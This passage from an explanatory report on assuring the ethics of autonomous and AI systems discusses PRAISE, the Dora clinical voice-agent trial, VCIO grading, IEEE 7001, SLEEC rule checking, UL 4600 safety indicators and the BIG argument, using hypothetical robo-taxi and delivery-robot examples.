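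Consultation may be a way to judge impact, but likelihood and duration need measurements. The company would need trial data on whether passengers' mobility improves, and would have to keep measuring the air near the station after the launch. Porter and colleagues demand evidence for an ethical reason, quoting the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". A company that merely hopes for cleaner air may not use that hope to justify the danger to pedestrians.

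The argument about harm has the same structure, with severity in place of impact. It covers far more than collisions. Passengers and pedestrians may feel anxious, the cameras may invade their privacy, suppliers may exploit their workers, and a vision system may recognise some pedestrians less reliably because its training images did not represent the city's population. Some of these risks may be justified because they are small, or because the people who bear them also benefit.

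Estimating likelihood again requires evidence, but severity is hard to measure when the harm isn't physical. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure psychological harm, invasion of privacy, discriminatory bias and economic exclusion, and whether each has a threshold below which the remaining risk is tolerable. A British safety engineer can apply ALARP to the risk of a collision, but there is no equally established test for how much filming of passers-by is tolerable. For now, Porter and colleagues advise recording the uncertainty and taking it into account in the later deliberation.

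The argument about autonomy concerns only those in close contact with the system, such as passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents and other drivers. The team has to show that the taxi doesn't deceive these people or unduly nudge or coerce them, and that it responds to the features of a situation that they would want it to. A woman travelling alone at night, for example, might not want her taxi to stop for a drunken stag party. People should also be able to give or refuse informed consent, and to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions.

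Consent is difficult here because pedestrians can't opt out of using the street. Porter and colleagues accept that trustworthy regulators may consent on people's behalf when asking everyone isn't feasible. This is a large concession for an argument about people's autonomy, and it makes the argument depend on whether the regulator deserves that trust.

Each of the three arguments produces a matrix, a table of its findings for each group. The table below condenses the three matrices for the robo-taxi, with illustrative entries for some groups.

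| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Convenient and perhaps cheaper trips | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Little say over whom the taxi picks up next |
| Pedestrians and residents | Slightly cleaner air | Injury, unwanted filming | No practical way to refuse |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of income | Must share the road with the taxis |
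| Operator | Revenue | Lawsuits, damage to reputation | Not assessed |
| City council | Lower transport costs | Money spent on street changes that fail | Not assessed |

The table has no total row, and PRAISE contains no formula for calculating a total. Porter and colleagues do not want anyone to automate the reasoning or treat it as a checklist.

### From the matrices to a judgement about justice

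The team now looks across the rows for combinations that Porter and colleagues, adapting Hansson's work on ethical risk analysis, consider impermissible. These are cases where a group bears only risk, bears risk for minimal benefit without compensation, or has its autonomy unduly constrained.

The human taxi drivers have a risk and no benefit, which is already an impermissible combination. The company could pay to retrain them or employ them elsewhere in the service. The pedestrians' position depends partly on a measurement. If the trial shows that the air has hardly improved, their benefit is minimal and the company owes them something more, perhaps safer crossings. The readings can't determine how small a benefit must be to count as minimal, but they can show that the company has been promising too much. If no change to the taxis, the service or the streets removes an impermissible combination,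 Porter and colleagues work on the assumption that deployment would be unacceptable.

The outcome depends a good deal on how the team defines the groups. Residents as a whole may gain from cleaner air, while those beside the taxi depot mostly get noise. A company that wanted to pass could define every group broadly enough to include some people who benefit.

The next step provides some protection against this, because the team considers whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues use "equitable" to describe a distribution that takes account of the injustice already present. Passengers in general may benefit while wheelchair users wait eleven minutes instead of six. Low-income residents may have to travel further to find affordable transport once the taxis change the local market. If the team discovers either problem, it may go back and redesign the service.

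Finally, specialists and affected groups, or representatives those groups trust, try to agree on what remains. They use a procedure called *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls used to work out principles of justice. The participants move between their intuitive judgements about the case, general ethical principles, and technical, financial or legal facts, and propose adjustments when these conflict. They reach equilibrium when everyone can endorse the result without making a further unpalatable compromise.

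For example, suppose a wheelchair user objects to the eleven-minute wait, and the group adopts the principle that disabled passengers should wait no longer than others. An engineer explains that only a tenth of the taxis have ramps and that fitting the rest would raise fares by 12%. A resident on a low income objects to the higher fares. Someone suggests keeping the taxis with ramps near the station. In a simulation, this cuts the wait to seven minutes at little cost. The wheelchair user agrees, provided that every new taxi has a ramp. The group has changed both the service and the principle, which is now roughly that disabled passengers should not wait longer than others if the operator could close the gap without charging poorer passengers more.

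In Porter and colleagues' sketch, residents might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. Other conditions include privacy guarantees, changes to the streets for vulnerable pedestrians, and compensation for the taxi drivers. The air quality standard is a number, but the people who will breathe the air helped choose it and know what happens if the council doesn't meet it.

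An agreement of this kind is evidence for the top claim but doesn't prove it. The claim is about what people could reasonably reject, while the meeting shows only what its participants accepted. Representatives may accept a bad bargain because they are tired or refuse a fair one out of stubbornness. An outsider can therefore judge the strength of the evidence only if the assurance case records the participants' reasons as well as their consent.

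Porter and colleagues also do not settle who belongs in the table. They ask whether it should include the miners who extract the minerals, the people who label training images, and future generations. Including everyone could make the work unmanageable, but they warn that a narrow scope could become "a form of wilful myopia".

### Who chooses the ethics

PRAISE comes with a particular standard of acceptability. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2019), instead let the developer declare an ethical position and then show that the vehicle conforms to it. They start from a practical problem with ALARP. Several designs may each reduce overall risk as far as is reasonably practicable but distribute it differently, and engineers have historically had no mechanism for recording the ethical reasons for choosing one.

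Menon and Alexander describe ten "risk profiles", each of which prioritises reducing certain risks. One prioritises reducing the most likely accidents, another the most catastrophic, and another those that endanger a chosen group such as children. Two profiles reflect different ideas of fairness. Suppose human drivers injure nine cyclists and four passengers over a given distance. A design that follows "fairness in improvement" might reduce both figures by two, to seven and two. A design that follows "fairness in outcome" would reduce the highest risk first, and might leave five cyclists and four passengers injured. Both designs leave nine people injured, so a developer who reported only the total would hide which kind of fairness the design follows.

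The assurance case then has to support five claims. First, the engineers followed a professional code of conduct. Second, they specified the vehicle's ethics adequately, and these ethics comply with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where it will drive. Third, they preserved the intent of these ethics when turning them into design requirements. Fourth, the vehicle's behaviour satisfies those requirements. Fifth, the engineers identify and reduce any conflict between these ethics and behaviour that emerges later, for instance because the vehicle keeps learning.

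The declared position can be selfish. One of Menon and Alexander's imaginary developers prioritises detecting and avoiding children because it wants to avoid the bad publicity of being first to injure one. Menon and Alexander deliberately allow such motives so that the assurance case can include everything ethically relevant about the vehicle, even what stakeholders may find unpalatable. They expect the justification for a selfish position to be comparatively weak, even when the resulting behaviour is acceptable. This is honest, but it makes most of the ethical argument depend on the claim that the vehicle complies with local norms, because a developer could document the other four claims perfectly for a vehicle that most pedestrians would object to.

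Writing the positions down also makes mistakes easier to find. Menon and Alexander define their "time-critical" profile as giving immediate harm priority over future harm. Their example, a developer who accepts a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now to avoid environmental damage, seems to do the reverse. A reader can notice this just by comparing the definition with the example.

Burr and Leslie want the people affected by a system to help decide what counts as ethical. They divide the work into reflection, action and justification, which continue from the first plans for the system to its withdrawal. Their running example is a hospital tool that predicts which incoming patients are likely to deteriorate. The team first reflects on its goal, such as greater health equity, and specifies what equity means in that hospital. It then acts, for instance by asking clinicians and social care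 workers whether people with poor access to healthcare are missing from the training data. Finally, it links the evidence from these actions to the goal.

The last link often depends on what Toulmin called a warrant. Suppose tests show that the tool satisfies a mathematical definition of fairness. The definition must suit the case for this to support the claim that the tool's results are fair. Burr and Leslie's example of a warrant is that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the definition after deliberation. The argument then includes both the metric and an account of who chose it and why, and a critic can dispute that account.

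Burr and Leslie would also involve stakeholders in designing the templates. Porter and colleagues supply a detailed pattern, PRAISE, and invite affected people to fill it in, check it and perhaps revise it, an approach they call a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up. Burr and Leslie think patterns will have more legitimacy if they emerge from assurance cases that happen to converge, or from deliberation with stakeholders. They use a simpler notation than GSN so that more people can take part. The drawback is that early teams have less guidance. For example, PRAISE includes a prompt to consider the consent of bystanders, which a team working without a pattern may overlook.

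This work has since produced software. The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) describes an open-source platform for digital health, developed with the Alan Turing Institute and a British government unit. Building an assurance case on the platform requires engaging stakeholders. York researchers have also incorporated PRAISE into a larger framework called the BIG argument.

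### The trial with Dora

Kaas and colleagues report the first application of PRAISE to a real system, an automated voice agent called Dora. Dora, made by Ufonia, telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, such as follow-up after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve trusts in Britain's National Health Service had commissioned it as of 2023.

Dora already had respectable results. In one study of cataract patients, it flagged 94% of the patients flagged by an ophthalmologist who did not know its decisions (its sensitivity), and cleared 86% of those the ophthalmologist cleared (its specificity). In routine use, 742 patients answered and completed a call, and 445 of them (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. In a third study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked how likely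 they were to recommend it.

Three people from the University of York and three from Ufonia wrote the paper and applied the pattern themselves in four workshops, and they thank two other people for early involvement. They filled in benefits and risks for patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer, but considered constraints on autonomy only for patients and clinicians. Many of the benefits to patients and providers were well supported. For example, one economic analysis compared 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones and estimated a saving of about £2,550.

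There was much less evidence about the effects on clinicians. The team had assumed that taking over routine calls would relieve clinicians, but realised that handling only difficult cases might burn them out faster. Trainees might also lose the routine calls they could practise on. It was unclear who would be liable if a clinician wrongly followed or wrongly ignored Dora's recommendation, and this cannot be determined from Dora's sensitivity of 94%.

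The workshop on autonomy made the clinicians' position look worse. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little chance to refuse it. They also can't easily intervene once the calls begin, because Dora's efficiency comes partly from calling, say, 80 patients at once. Kaas and colleagues worried that clinicians would become a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who take the blame for a machine's failures despite having little control over it.

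Patients who speak little English, have complicated needs or dislike the telephone might also receive worse care, or feel that they did. Even patients who could not use Dora benefited to some extent, because it freed clinicians' time. On one cataract pathway, this cut the average wait for follow-up from six weeks to a target of three or four.

The team found no clear case of an impermissible combination of roles, but only by assuming that the constraints on patients and clinicians were not "undue". It then proposed offering patients a human caller or a number to ring, clarifying who is responsible when something goes wrong, supporting clinicians' professional development, and reinvesting some of the gains in staff and infrastructure.

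The trial shows that a team can work through the pattern and get practical suggestions from it. Kaas and colleagues also believe it exposed problems they might otherwise have overlooked, particularly those affecting clinicians. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group using another method, and an ordinary discussion with a few ward doctors might have raised the same problems sooner.

The workshops also could not establish that the people affected would accept Dora, because patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators were due to join later. Half of the paper's authors worked for the company whose product they were assessing. The reflective equilibrium they sought was therefore an agreement among researchers and the developer about what other people could reasonably reject. Kaas and colleagues call the results interim and do not claim to have proved that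 Dora is ethically acceptable. They also left out environmental damage and had no common scale for comparing, for example, a patient's better health with a clinician's loss of control.

The University of York's web page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* gives the Dora study as its example of the method in action. Dora has changed since that study. Hazel, Brandt and colleagues (2026), who compared real calls made by earlier and later versions, describe it as powered by a large language model. In the earlier calls, patients gave minimal and delayed answers to questions about their wellbeing, which lends some support to a risk identified in the 2023 workshops, that patients might not be able to express themselves fully to Dora. But the workshops assessed the older system, so a team relying on their conclusions now would have to show that each one still holds.

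### Vague words, powerful voices and the point of failure

Critics of ethical principles find them too vague to guide anyone. One critic, Munn, calls them meaningless, isolated from engineering practice, and toothless. Porter and colleagues answer that PRAISE defines its main terms, gives trade-offs a specific place in the argument, and leaves room for the detailed work Munn prefers, such as examining where training data came from. They also expect the principles to gain force as regulators adopt ethical frameworks.

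These answers help, but the definitions contain further vague words. "Respect autonomy" becomes "do not constrain autonomy unduly", and the Dora team got stuck on "unduly". A better defence is that vague standards can become clearer through use. "Reasonably practicable" was imprecise before the Court of Appeal interpreted it in 1949, and British engineers have worked with it ever since. A collection of ethics cases, including some that reviewers had rejected, could clarify "unduly" in the same way. Burr and Leslie's idea of letting patterns emerge from completed cases would suit this well, but it requires many more cases than the Dora study provides.

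Porter and colleagues also admit that powerful parties could dominate the deliberation behind the justice argument. The taxi company has lawyers, data and paid staff, while the displaced drivers may have a single unpaid representative. Rawls proposed that people choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants can think this way, and prefer to hold them to a shared aim of reaching a result that everyone could justify to everyone else. They recommend adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on course.

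The definition of acceptability also helps in principle. If the company dominated the meeting to the drivers' disadvantage, the drivers could reasonably reject the outcome, so the top claim would be false. But somebody has to notice this and say so, and the company will often pay for the assurance case and may choose the participants. People who already want to deploy a system are also prone to confirmation bias. Burr and Leslie argue that a structured case is harder to use as a cover for bad conduct, because it exposes weak reasoning to outsiders. That only works if outsiders can see the case and have the time and knowledge to examine it. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that trade secrets and limited technical literacy often prevent this.

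Defenders can add that using a formula instead doesn't remove the imbalance of power. A company that chooses the formula's weights decides whose interests count, usually without involving affected people such as taxi drivers. Even a bad consultation meeting leaves a list of attendees that a journalist or regulator can check.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is telling when an ethical claim has failed. A car that must stop within 40 metres fails if it needs 45. The claim that nobody could reasonably reject the taxis has no such limit, and its author can answer each new complaint by adding to the argument. Menon and Alexander accept that no vehicle can be "100% ethical" and suggest reading their top claim as true only so far as is reasonably practicable. Burr and Leslie regard openness to revision as a strength, since new objections and evidence should be able to overturn an argument. But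 people may also be able to keep revising an argument without ever having to abandon it.

PRAISE sets some conditions under which a claim should fail. If taxi drivers bear only risk and nobody compensates them, the company is not allowed to deploy, however well written its argument is. That test is fairly firm, because a reviewer can check whether the drivers received anything. The test for undue constraints is much less firm, and the Dora team passed it by making an assumption.

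The participants could make the softer tests firmer by agreeing in advance on what would change their minds, as in the sketch where the council reconsiders the service if air quality worsens. They might agree, for instance, that the company will stop picking up extra passengers at night if more than one lone traveller in 50 reports feeling unsafe. They would have to argue about the threshold, and some would want one in 500. But once they agreed on one, the company could no longer answer every complaint with a better explanation.

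## Proposals that combine argument and measurement

A taxi company and its passengers might agree to end shared night rides if more than one lone traveller in 50 feels unsafe. They would need to argue for that limit, then measure whether it has been exceeded. Several research groups and standards bodies have built methods around this kind of agreement. The methods connect argument and measurement in different ways, and most of the difficulties arise in making that connection.

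### From values to letter grades

In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, proposed grading AI systems on values such as transparency. Most of these values were already common to ethics guidelines. According to the abstract in the AI Standards Hub's *From principles to practice*, the guidelines were hard to enforce because they lacked specific and verifiable principles.

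*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the proposal into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines what would fulfil or violate the value, for example the documentation of data sets. Indicators are questions ("Is the data's origin documented?"), and observables are the possible answers, graded from A to G. A product gets an A on that question if structured datasheets describe in detail who collected the data, how they collected it and how they handled it, and a G if there is no documentation.

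The specification covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Assessors mostly examine the company's records and working methods. For instance, a user interface gets an A if the company based it on feedback from users and other affected people, and a lower grade if the company designed it without consulting them. VDE (2022) modelled the scheme on the energy-efficiency labels on household appliances. The comparison is slightly generous, because these grades are harder to check than a fridge's electricity use, which anyone with a meter can measure.

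Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote the 2020 report's warning that nobody can simply deduce the criteria from the values, or the indicators from the criteria. People have to deliberate again at each level. An A for data documentation therefore depends on earlier agreements that documentation is part of transparency, that datasheets are a good form for it, and that a datasheet with gaps deserves a B. The specification's tables record these agreements but not the reasons for them, so a critic who disputes a grade boundary has little to argue against.

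To combine the grades, the assessor converts the letters to scores, starting with 0 for A and 1 for B. A criterion's score is the rounded average of its indicators' scores. For example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1, so the criterion gets a B. The assessor then averages the criteria's scores, with equal weights, to get a letter for the value.

Some indicators can override the average for their criterion. A G on a "negative anchor", which is a necessary condition, gives the whole criterion a G. An A on a "positive anchor", a sufficient condition, gives it an A. For example, a company that can justify its claim that its data set contains no personal data gets an A for protecting personal data. Assessors may skip questions that don't apply, and if a product uses several data sets, the worst answer counts.

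The anchors have no effect above the criterion level, which can produce strange results. One of the three privacy criteria is a single question about whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A "no" gets a G. If the letters are scored from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, a company that breaks the law but gets an A on the other two criteria averages 2. Its product would carry a C for privacy, and a customer who saw only the label would not learn about the violation. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade and do not claim that a C is acceptable. Their specification leaves companies, users and governments to set their own minimums. A city could, for example, require an A on the GDPR question and ignore the average.

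The scheme rates each of the five values separately rather than averaging them. Hallensleben (2023), who led the VDE project, gives "Privacy A, Transparency D" as an example of the profile a product might receive. Someone buying a system for a hospital or a car park can then decide whether the D matters for that use.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* records that the group acknowledged in 2020 that its report did not have all the answers. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) consider the scheme practicable and easy to understand, but object that it has no principles between its values and its criteria. Values describe what is good, but developers need principles to guide what they do. They added this level and applied the extended version to a robot that searches for radiological hazards and to a system that swaps faces in images.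 They argue that any such blueprint needs adapting to each system. This is sensible, but it makes a label less useful, because customers can't compare two products graded on different questions.

Martin and colleagues developed and evaluated the extended scheme themselves. Their case studies show that people can fill it in for two very different systems, but not that two independent assessors would give the same grades or that products with better grades treat people better.

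### Levels without a total

IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers only transparency and uses no averages. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the general public (including bystanders), certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers such as lawyers. For each audience, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) up to 5. At a low level, users get documentation that explains how the system works. At a higher level, they can ask the system why it has just done something, and at a still higher level, they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The assessor checks whether the system has the property each level requires.

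The levels are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. Averaging levels across audiences would make even less sense than treating these steps as equal. A robo-taxi might reach level 4 for accident investigators because it records everything, and level 1 for bystanders because it gives them almost no information. The average of 2.5 would describe neither audience's situation, and the recorded data doesn't help bystanders, who can't access it.

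Developers still have to argue for how much transparency each audience needs. Level 1 for the public might be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner that never leaves the house, but the developer of an autonomous taxi would have to give reasons for choosing it. A developer can set the required levels at the start of a project and have someone compare them with the levels the finished system achieves, which connects the argument to the assessment.

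A system can meet the definition of a level without helping anyone. For example, an explanation that appears as soon as a user asks for it may still be incomprehensible. There doesn't seem to be a published trial of whether people understand systems better at each successive level, so a developer who claims that they do would need to test this with real users.

### Rules with exceptions

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for turning these norms, abbreviated as SLEEC, into rules that a computer can check. A team first lists what the machine can sense and do, then writes rules with the help of ethicists, lawyers, users and others. The team then checks the rules for defects, builds them into the machine, and verifies that the machine obeys them. If any stage fails,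 the machine should not go into service.

Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Nobody can program "respect autonomy" directly, so the team chooses a proxy for it, such as whether the user assents. The robot must be able to detect the proxy, in this case through voice recognition. The team then writes a rule in a restricted language that resembles English. The rule for mealtimes is:

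> when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

The main clause is meant to protect the user's health, and the exception is meant to avoid interrupting the user. (The researchers call such exceptions "defeaters", a term that in an assurance case means reasons to doubt a claim.) People have to settle the proxy, the exception and the ten minutes by argument. Software can then check whether the rules are consistent with each other and whether the robot follows them.

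Two more of the robot's rules can conflict, which shows why checking is worthwhile. If a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth.

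A model checker, a program that explores the sequences of events a set of rules allows, found this conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves time to report a fire. This resolves the conflict, but the robot then respects a refusal for only one minute even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have preserved the user's autonomy when there was no fire. Both repairs make the rules consistent, so a model checker could not have shown which is better.

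A second tool, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), checks the whole set of rules together for defects. A rule may be redundant, or it may conflict with others, either whenever it applies or only in particular situations. The set may also be too weak to prevent something undesirable, or so strict that the machine can't do its job. For the care robot, the tool reported that the rules were too restrictive for the robot's purpose.

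Kolyakov and colleagues tested an early version of the tool with eight people, two of them engineers and the rest from fields such as law, medicine and philosophy. The participants wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped identify 40 defects, about one for every six rules. This suggests that even experts easily write rules that don't fit together. The participants complained that the tool gave them too much irrelevant information and they often had to guess what was wrong when they mistyped something.

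The researchers then improved the tool and ran a small controlled experiment with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each used the old version on some case studies and the new version on others. All four resolved defects in 23% to 62% less time with the new version. Since each person used the two versions on different cases, some of the saving may reflect easier cases. The new version also completed words automatically, which would speed up typing. More importantly, the experiment compared two versions of one tool, so it did not test whether people write better rules with the tool than without it.

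"Better" would also have to mean more than consistent, because a care robot could follow a consistent set of rules and still ignore its user completely. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates such rules into formal logic so that standard reasoning software can process them, but it says that a comprehensive ethical review of the whole system remains essential. A reviewer might ask, for example, whether a confused person's "no" is a good proxy for autonomy.

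### Metrics that test a claim

SLEEC checking happens mostly before a machine goes into service. UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories for the safety of driverless vehicles and similar products, deals more with what happens afterwards. It requires a safety case and uses *safety performance indicators* to check whether the case still holds. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer rely on the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

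Suppose a robo-taxi has two computers, and its safety case assumes that each will fail about once a year, so both will almost never fail at the same time. On the road, one of them fails every day, but the other takes over and the passengers notice nothing. The taxi has had no crashes, even though its safety case is wrong about how often the computers fail. Counting computer failures would reveal this error well before both computers fail at once.

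The indicators in UL 4600 serve a different purpose from ordinary performance figures. Fuel consumption, for example, shows whether a taxi is cheap to run, but no claim in the safety case depends on it. The indicators include collisions, near misses and traffic violations, how often hazards occur compared with what the designers expected, and whether emergency fallbacks work as often as the case assumes.

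One indicator counts surprises, meaning situations the designers had not considered. The rate at which they occur roughly indicates how many are still to come. The rate may rise because the software has got worse or the streets have changed, and a fall is encouraging only if people are still looking for surprises.

This method could also be used for ethical claims. A claim that wheelchair users get a comparable taxi service could have an indicator based on their waiting times. The method would also suit Koopman and Widen's proposal to judge vehicles by several separate criteria, since each criterion could have its own indicators. The threshold is harder to set, though. In the two-computer example, it comes from the argument's assumption of one failure a year. A claim that something does not happen "unduly" contains no such figure, so people have to agree on one.

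The reasoning behind safety performance indicators is persuasive, but the evidence for them is mainly examples like the failing computer. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers who use them discover false claims sooner than similar developers who don't.

### From fairness down to training data

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a single structure intended to join ethical and technical assurance. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument is balanced because it considers safety together with other ethical matters, such as privacy. It is integrated because it connects the social, ethical and technical parts, and grounded because it builds on established safety practice.

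According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, BIG builds on three earlier methods from York. PRAISE provides the ethical argument. SACE covers where the whole autonomous system will operate, which situations there are hazardous, and what the system does outside the conditions its designers planned for. AMLAS covers components that learn from data, and calls for an argument that the developers set the right safety requirements for a component, trained it on suitable data and tested it properly.

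A top-level ethical claim can therefore lead to requirements for individual components. Suppose the ethical argument for a robo-taxi includes the claim that the taxi must not expose wheelchair users to more danger than other pedestrians. At the system level, the taxi must detect a wheelchair user early enough to stop. The vision software team then needs enough wheelchair users in its training images and must report test results for them separately.

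Measurements can also serve as evidence in the ethical argument. If the software recognises 99% of walking adults but only 91% of wheelchair users, a technical team might average the two figures or decide that 91% is good enough because the brakes and other sensors compensate. In a combined assurance case, the gap also counts as evidence about justice, and someone has to explain why wheelchair users should accept it.

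*Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023), an earlier paper from the same research programme, addresses a problem that any joined case will face. Engineers measure safety by the risk or rate of accidents and air quality by measures such as particle density, and there is no natural way to add the two. McDermid, Burton and Porter propose comparing several designs side by side, early enough that changing the design is still cheap.

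McDermid and colleagues describe a hypothetical city whose 50 diesel buses provide 250,000 passenger-kilometres of travel a day. The council wants to replace them with autonomous electric vehicles. Its planners propose different mixes of vehicles and consider how each would affect people who prefer to travel alone, large families, parents with pushchairs and people with limited mobility. Tables summarise the benefits, harms and effects on autonomy, with the figures kept in their own units throughout, and the council chooses between the mixes in the argument about justice. McDermid and colleagues tried to use realistic data for matters such as the vehicles' carbon footprint.

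BIG itself has little evidence behind it so far. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* says the approach applies to many sectors, including shipping, cars and healthcare. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a partner in the York centre, calls it scalable and practical but does not report a trial of the whole argument. The study of Dora, the telephone agent for patients, tested only the PRAISE part, and its results are interim. Joining three methods may well be useful, but the links between them could fail, so a trial would have to test those too.

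### A delivery robot on the pavement

An imaginary delivery service shows how these ideas might work together. A company wants to use 30 robots to carry groceries along the pavements of one district. Each robot is as wide as a pushchair and moves at walking pace. The company's assurance case includes the claim that the robots do not unduly restrict pedestrians.

Everyone on a pavement restricts everyone else a little, so the company has to define "unduly". It meets residents, including wheelchair users, blind people and parents of small children. They agree that a restriction is undue if it forces someone off the pavement, makes people wait often or for long, or mainly affects those who find it hardest to get out of the way. The company then gives four reasons for its claim.

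| Reason | Support |
|---|---|
| The robots give way to pedestrians | A rule that software has checked for conflicts, and tests of whether the robots obey it |
| The routes leave enough room | A map of pavement widths that excludes any place where a wheelchair could not pass a stationary robot |
| Pedestrians can get problems fixed | A phone number on each robot, and records of how fast the company responds |
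| The district gets something in return | Free delivery for housebound residents, plus reasons why this is fair to people who never order anything |

A SLEEC-style rule for giving way might require the robot to pull aside within two seconds when a pedestrian approaches or, if the pavement is narrow, to reverse to a wider spot. A second rule requires a robot crossing a road to keep going until it reaches the other side. A checker would find that these rules conflict when a wheelchair user is coming down the ramp the robot needs to climb, because the robot must then both reverse and keep going. The company and the residents have to decide who waits and where.

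The company also chooses two indicators to test the claim once the robots are working. The first is the number of *forced moves* per 1,000 encounters. A forced move occurs when a pedestrian steps off the pavement or stops for more than three seconds because of a robot. The robots' cameras record the encounters, and an observer in the street checks a sample. The second is the number of *blocked ramps*, which occur when a robot stands for more than ten seconds on a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user would need.

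The company must reopen the argument if any one street has more than 5 forced moves per 1,000 encounters over four weeks, or if the robots block any one ramp more than twice in a week. It must then withdraw the robots from that street and consult the residents again, not just adjust the software.

In the first four weeks there are 40,000 encounters and 120 forced moves across the district, or 3 per 1,000. That rate would be acceptable if the residents had agreed to a threshold for the whole district. But on a street beside a clinic, where scaffolding has narrowed the pavement, there are 2,000 encounters and 30 forced moves, or 15 per 1,000. The robots gave way as designed, so the company doesn't need to doubt the first reason in its table. The second, about room, is false for this street, and the company has to correct the map or avoid the street until the scaffolding comes down.

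The assurance case should also state what the indicators miss:

- A nervous pedestrian may stop using the street altogether. This removes her from the count, so the number of forced moves can fall because the robots have become more of a restriction.
- A blind man may get a fright when a robot passes close by, without stopping for three seconds or leaving the pavement.
- The company counts only its own robots, while residents may meet those of four companies on one walk to the shops.
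- Neither indicator registers how people feel about the cameras.

To cover some of these gaps, the company could pay an independent researcher to interview residents twice a year, including some who no longer walk there. The residents might insist that their answers can be grounds for reopening the argument even when both figures are low. Otherwise the company could dismiss any complaint about a problem its indicators cannot detect.

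### One case or two processes

The company could instead keep ethics and engineering separate. A panel would write an ethical impact assessment, a report on how the robots would affect different people, and the engineers would prepare an ordinary safety case.

This separation has advantages. The panel doesn't have to learn the engineers' notation or wait for their test results. It can ask whether the district needs delivery robots, which is an awkward question to raise in a document written to get them approved. Any objection appears in a separate report under the panel members' names, whereas in a joined case it might be one weak branch among 200 well-supported ones. Two groups that work independently are also less likely to make the same mistake.

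Problems arise when the system changes after approval. Suppose the panel approved robots that travel at 4 km/h. At that speed, a robot takes about seven seconds to cross a road eight metres wide. The engineers later raise the speed to 6 km/h, which cuts the crossing to under five seconds. This reduces the risk from cars and strengthens the engineers' safety case. But the robots now also approach pedestrians 50% faster, and nobody has told the panel. In a joined case, the speed would be part of the context for both the safety claim and the claim about pedestrians, so whoever changed it would have to review both.

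A case that combines ethical argument and measurement has to address residents' objections, because they count against a claim that the approval depends on. If the argument and the measurements are in separate reports, whoever has to choose between them may have no written reasons to work from.

The combined case is a much larger document, and few people can follow it from the argument about justice down to the training images. McDermid and colleagues admit that the range of possible concerns is vast, so they would limit the case to those that the design can affect and that are within the designers' control or influence. This makes the work manageable but may leave out what matters most to the people affected. For example, residents have to squeeze past on pavements narrowed by scaffolding, but the robot company didn't put up the scaffolding and doesn't decide how wide the pavements are.

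Joining the arguments can also shift power towards the engineers, who know the notation and usually maintain the document. One remedy is to keep a single case but put the panel in charge of the ethical claims, with its own budget and the right to reopen a claim that the engineers consider settled. A company that updates its software every week would probably find this slow. For a robot in a closed warehouse, two documents might be enough, along with a list of changes that the engineers must report to the panel.

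Nobody seems to have assured the same system with both a joined case and separate processes and compared the results. A small trial wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give identical robots to several teams, with half using a joined case and half using separate processes, then raise the robots' speed halfway through and see which teams notice that a claim about pedestrians needs to be reviewed.

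## Whether metrics can capture ethical properties

The imaginary delivery company counted forced moves and blocked ramps to find out whether its robots unduly restricted pedestrians. Both counts missed the nervous woman who had stopped using the street. An engineer might treat this as a gap to fill with another indicator. A sceptic would say that the company has replaced the property it cared about with something easier to count, and that a third indicator would repeat the substitution.

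Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that social scientists have been measuring abstract and contested concepts, such as ideology and democracy, for over fifty years. They think that people who evaluate AI systems face the same kind of task and could borrow social scientists' methods.

### From a concept to a number

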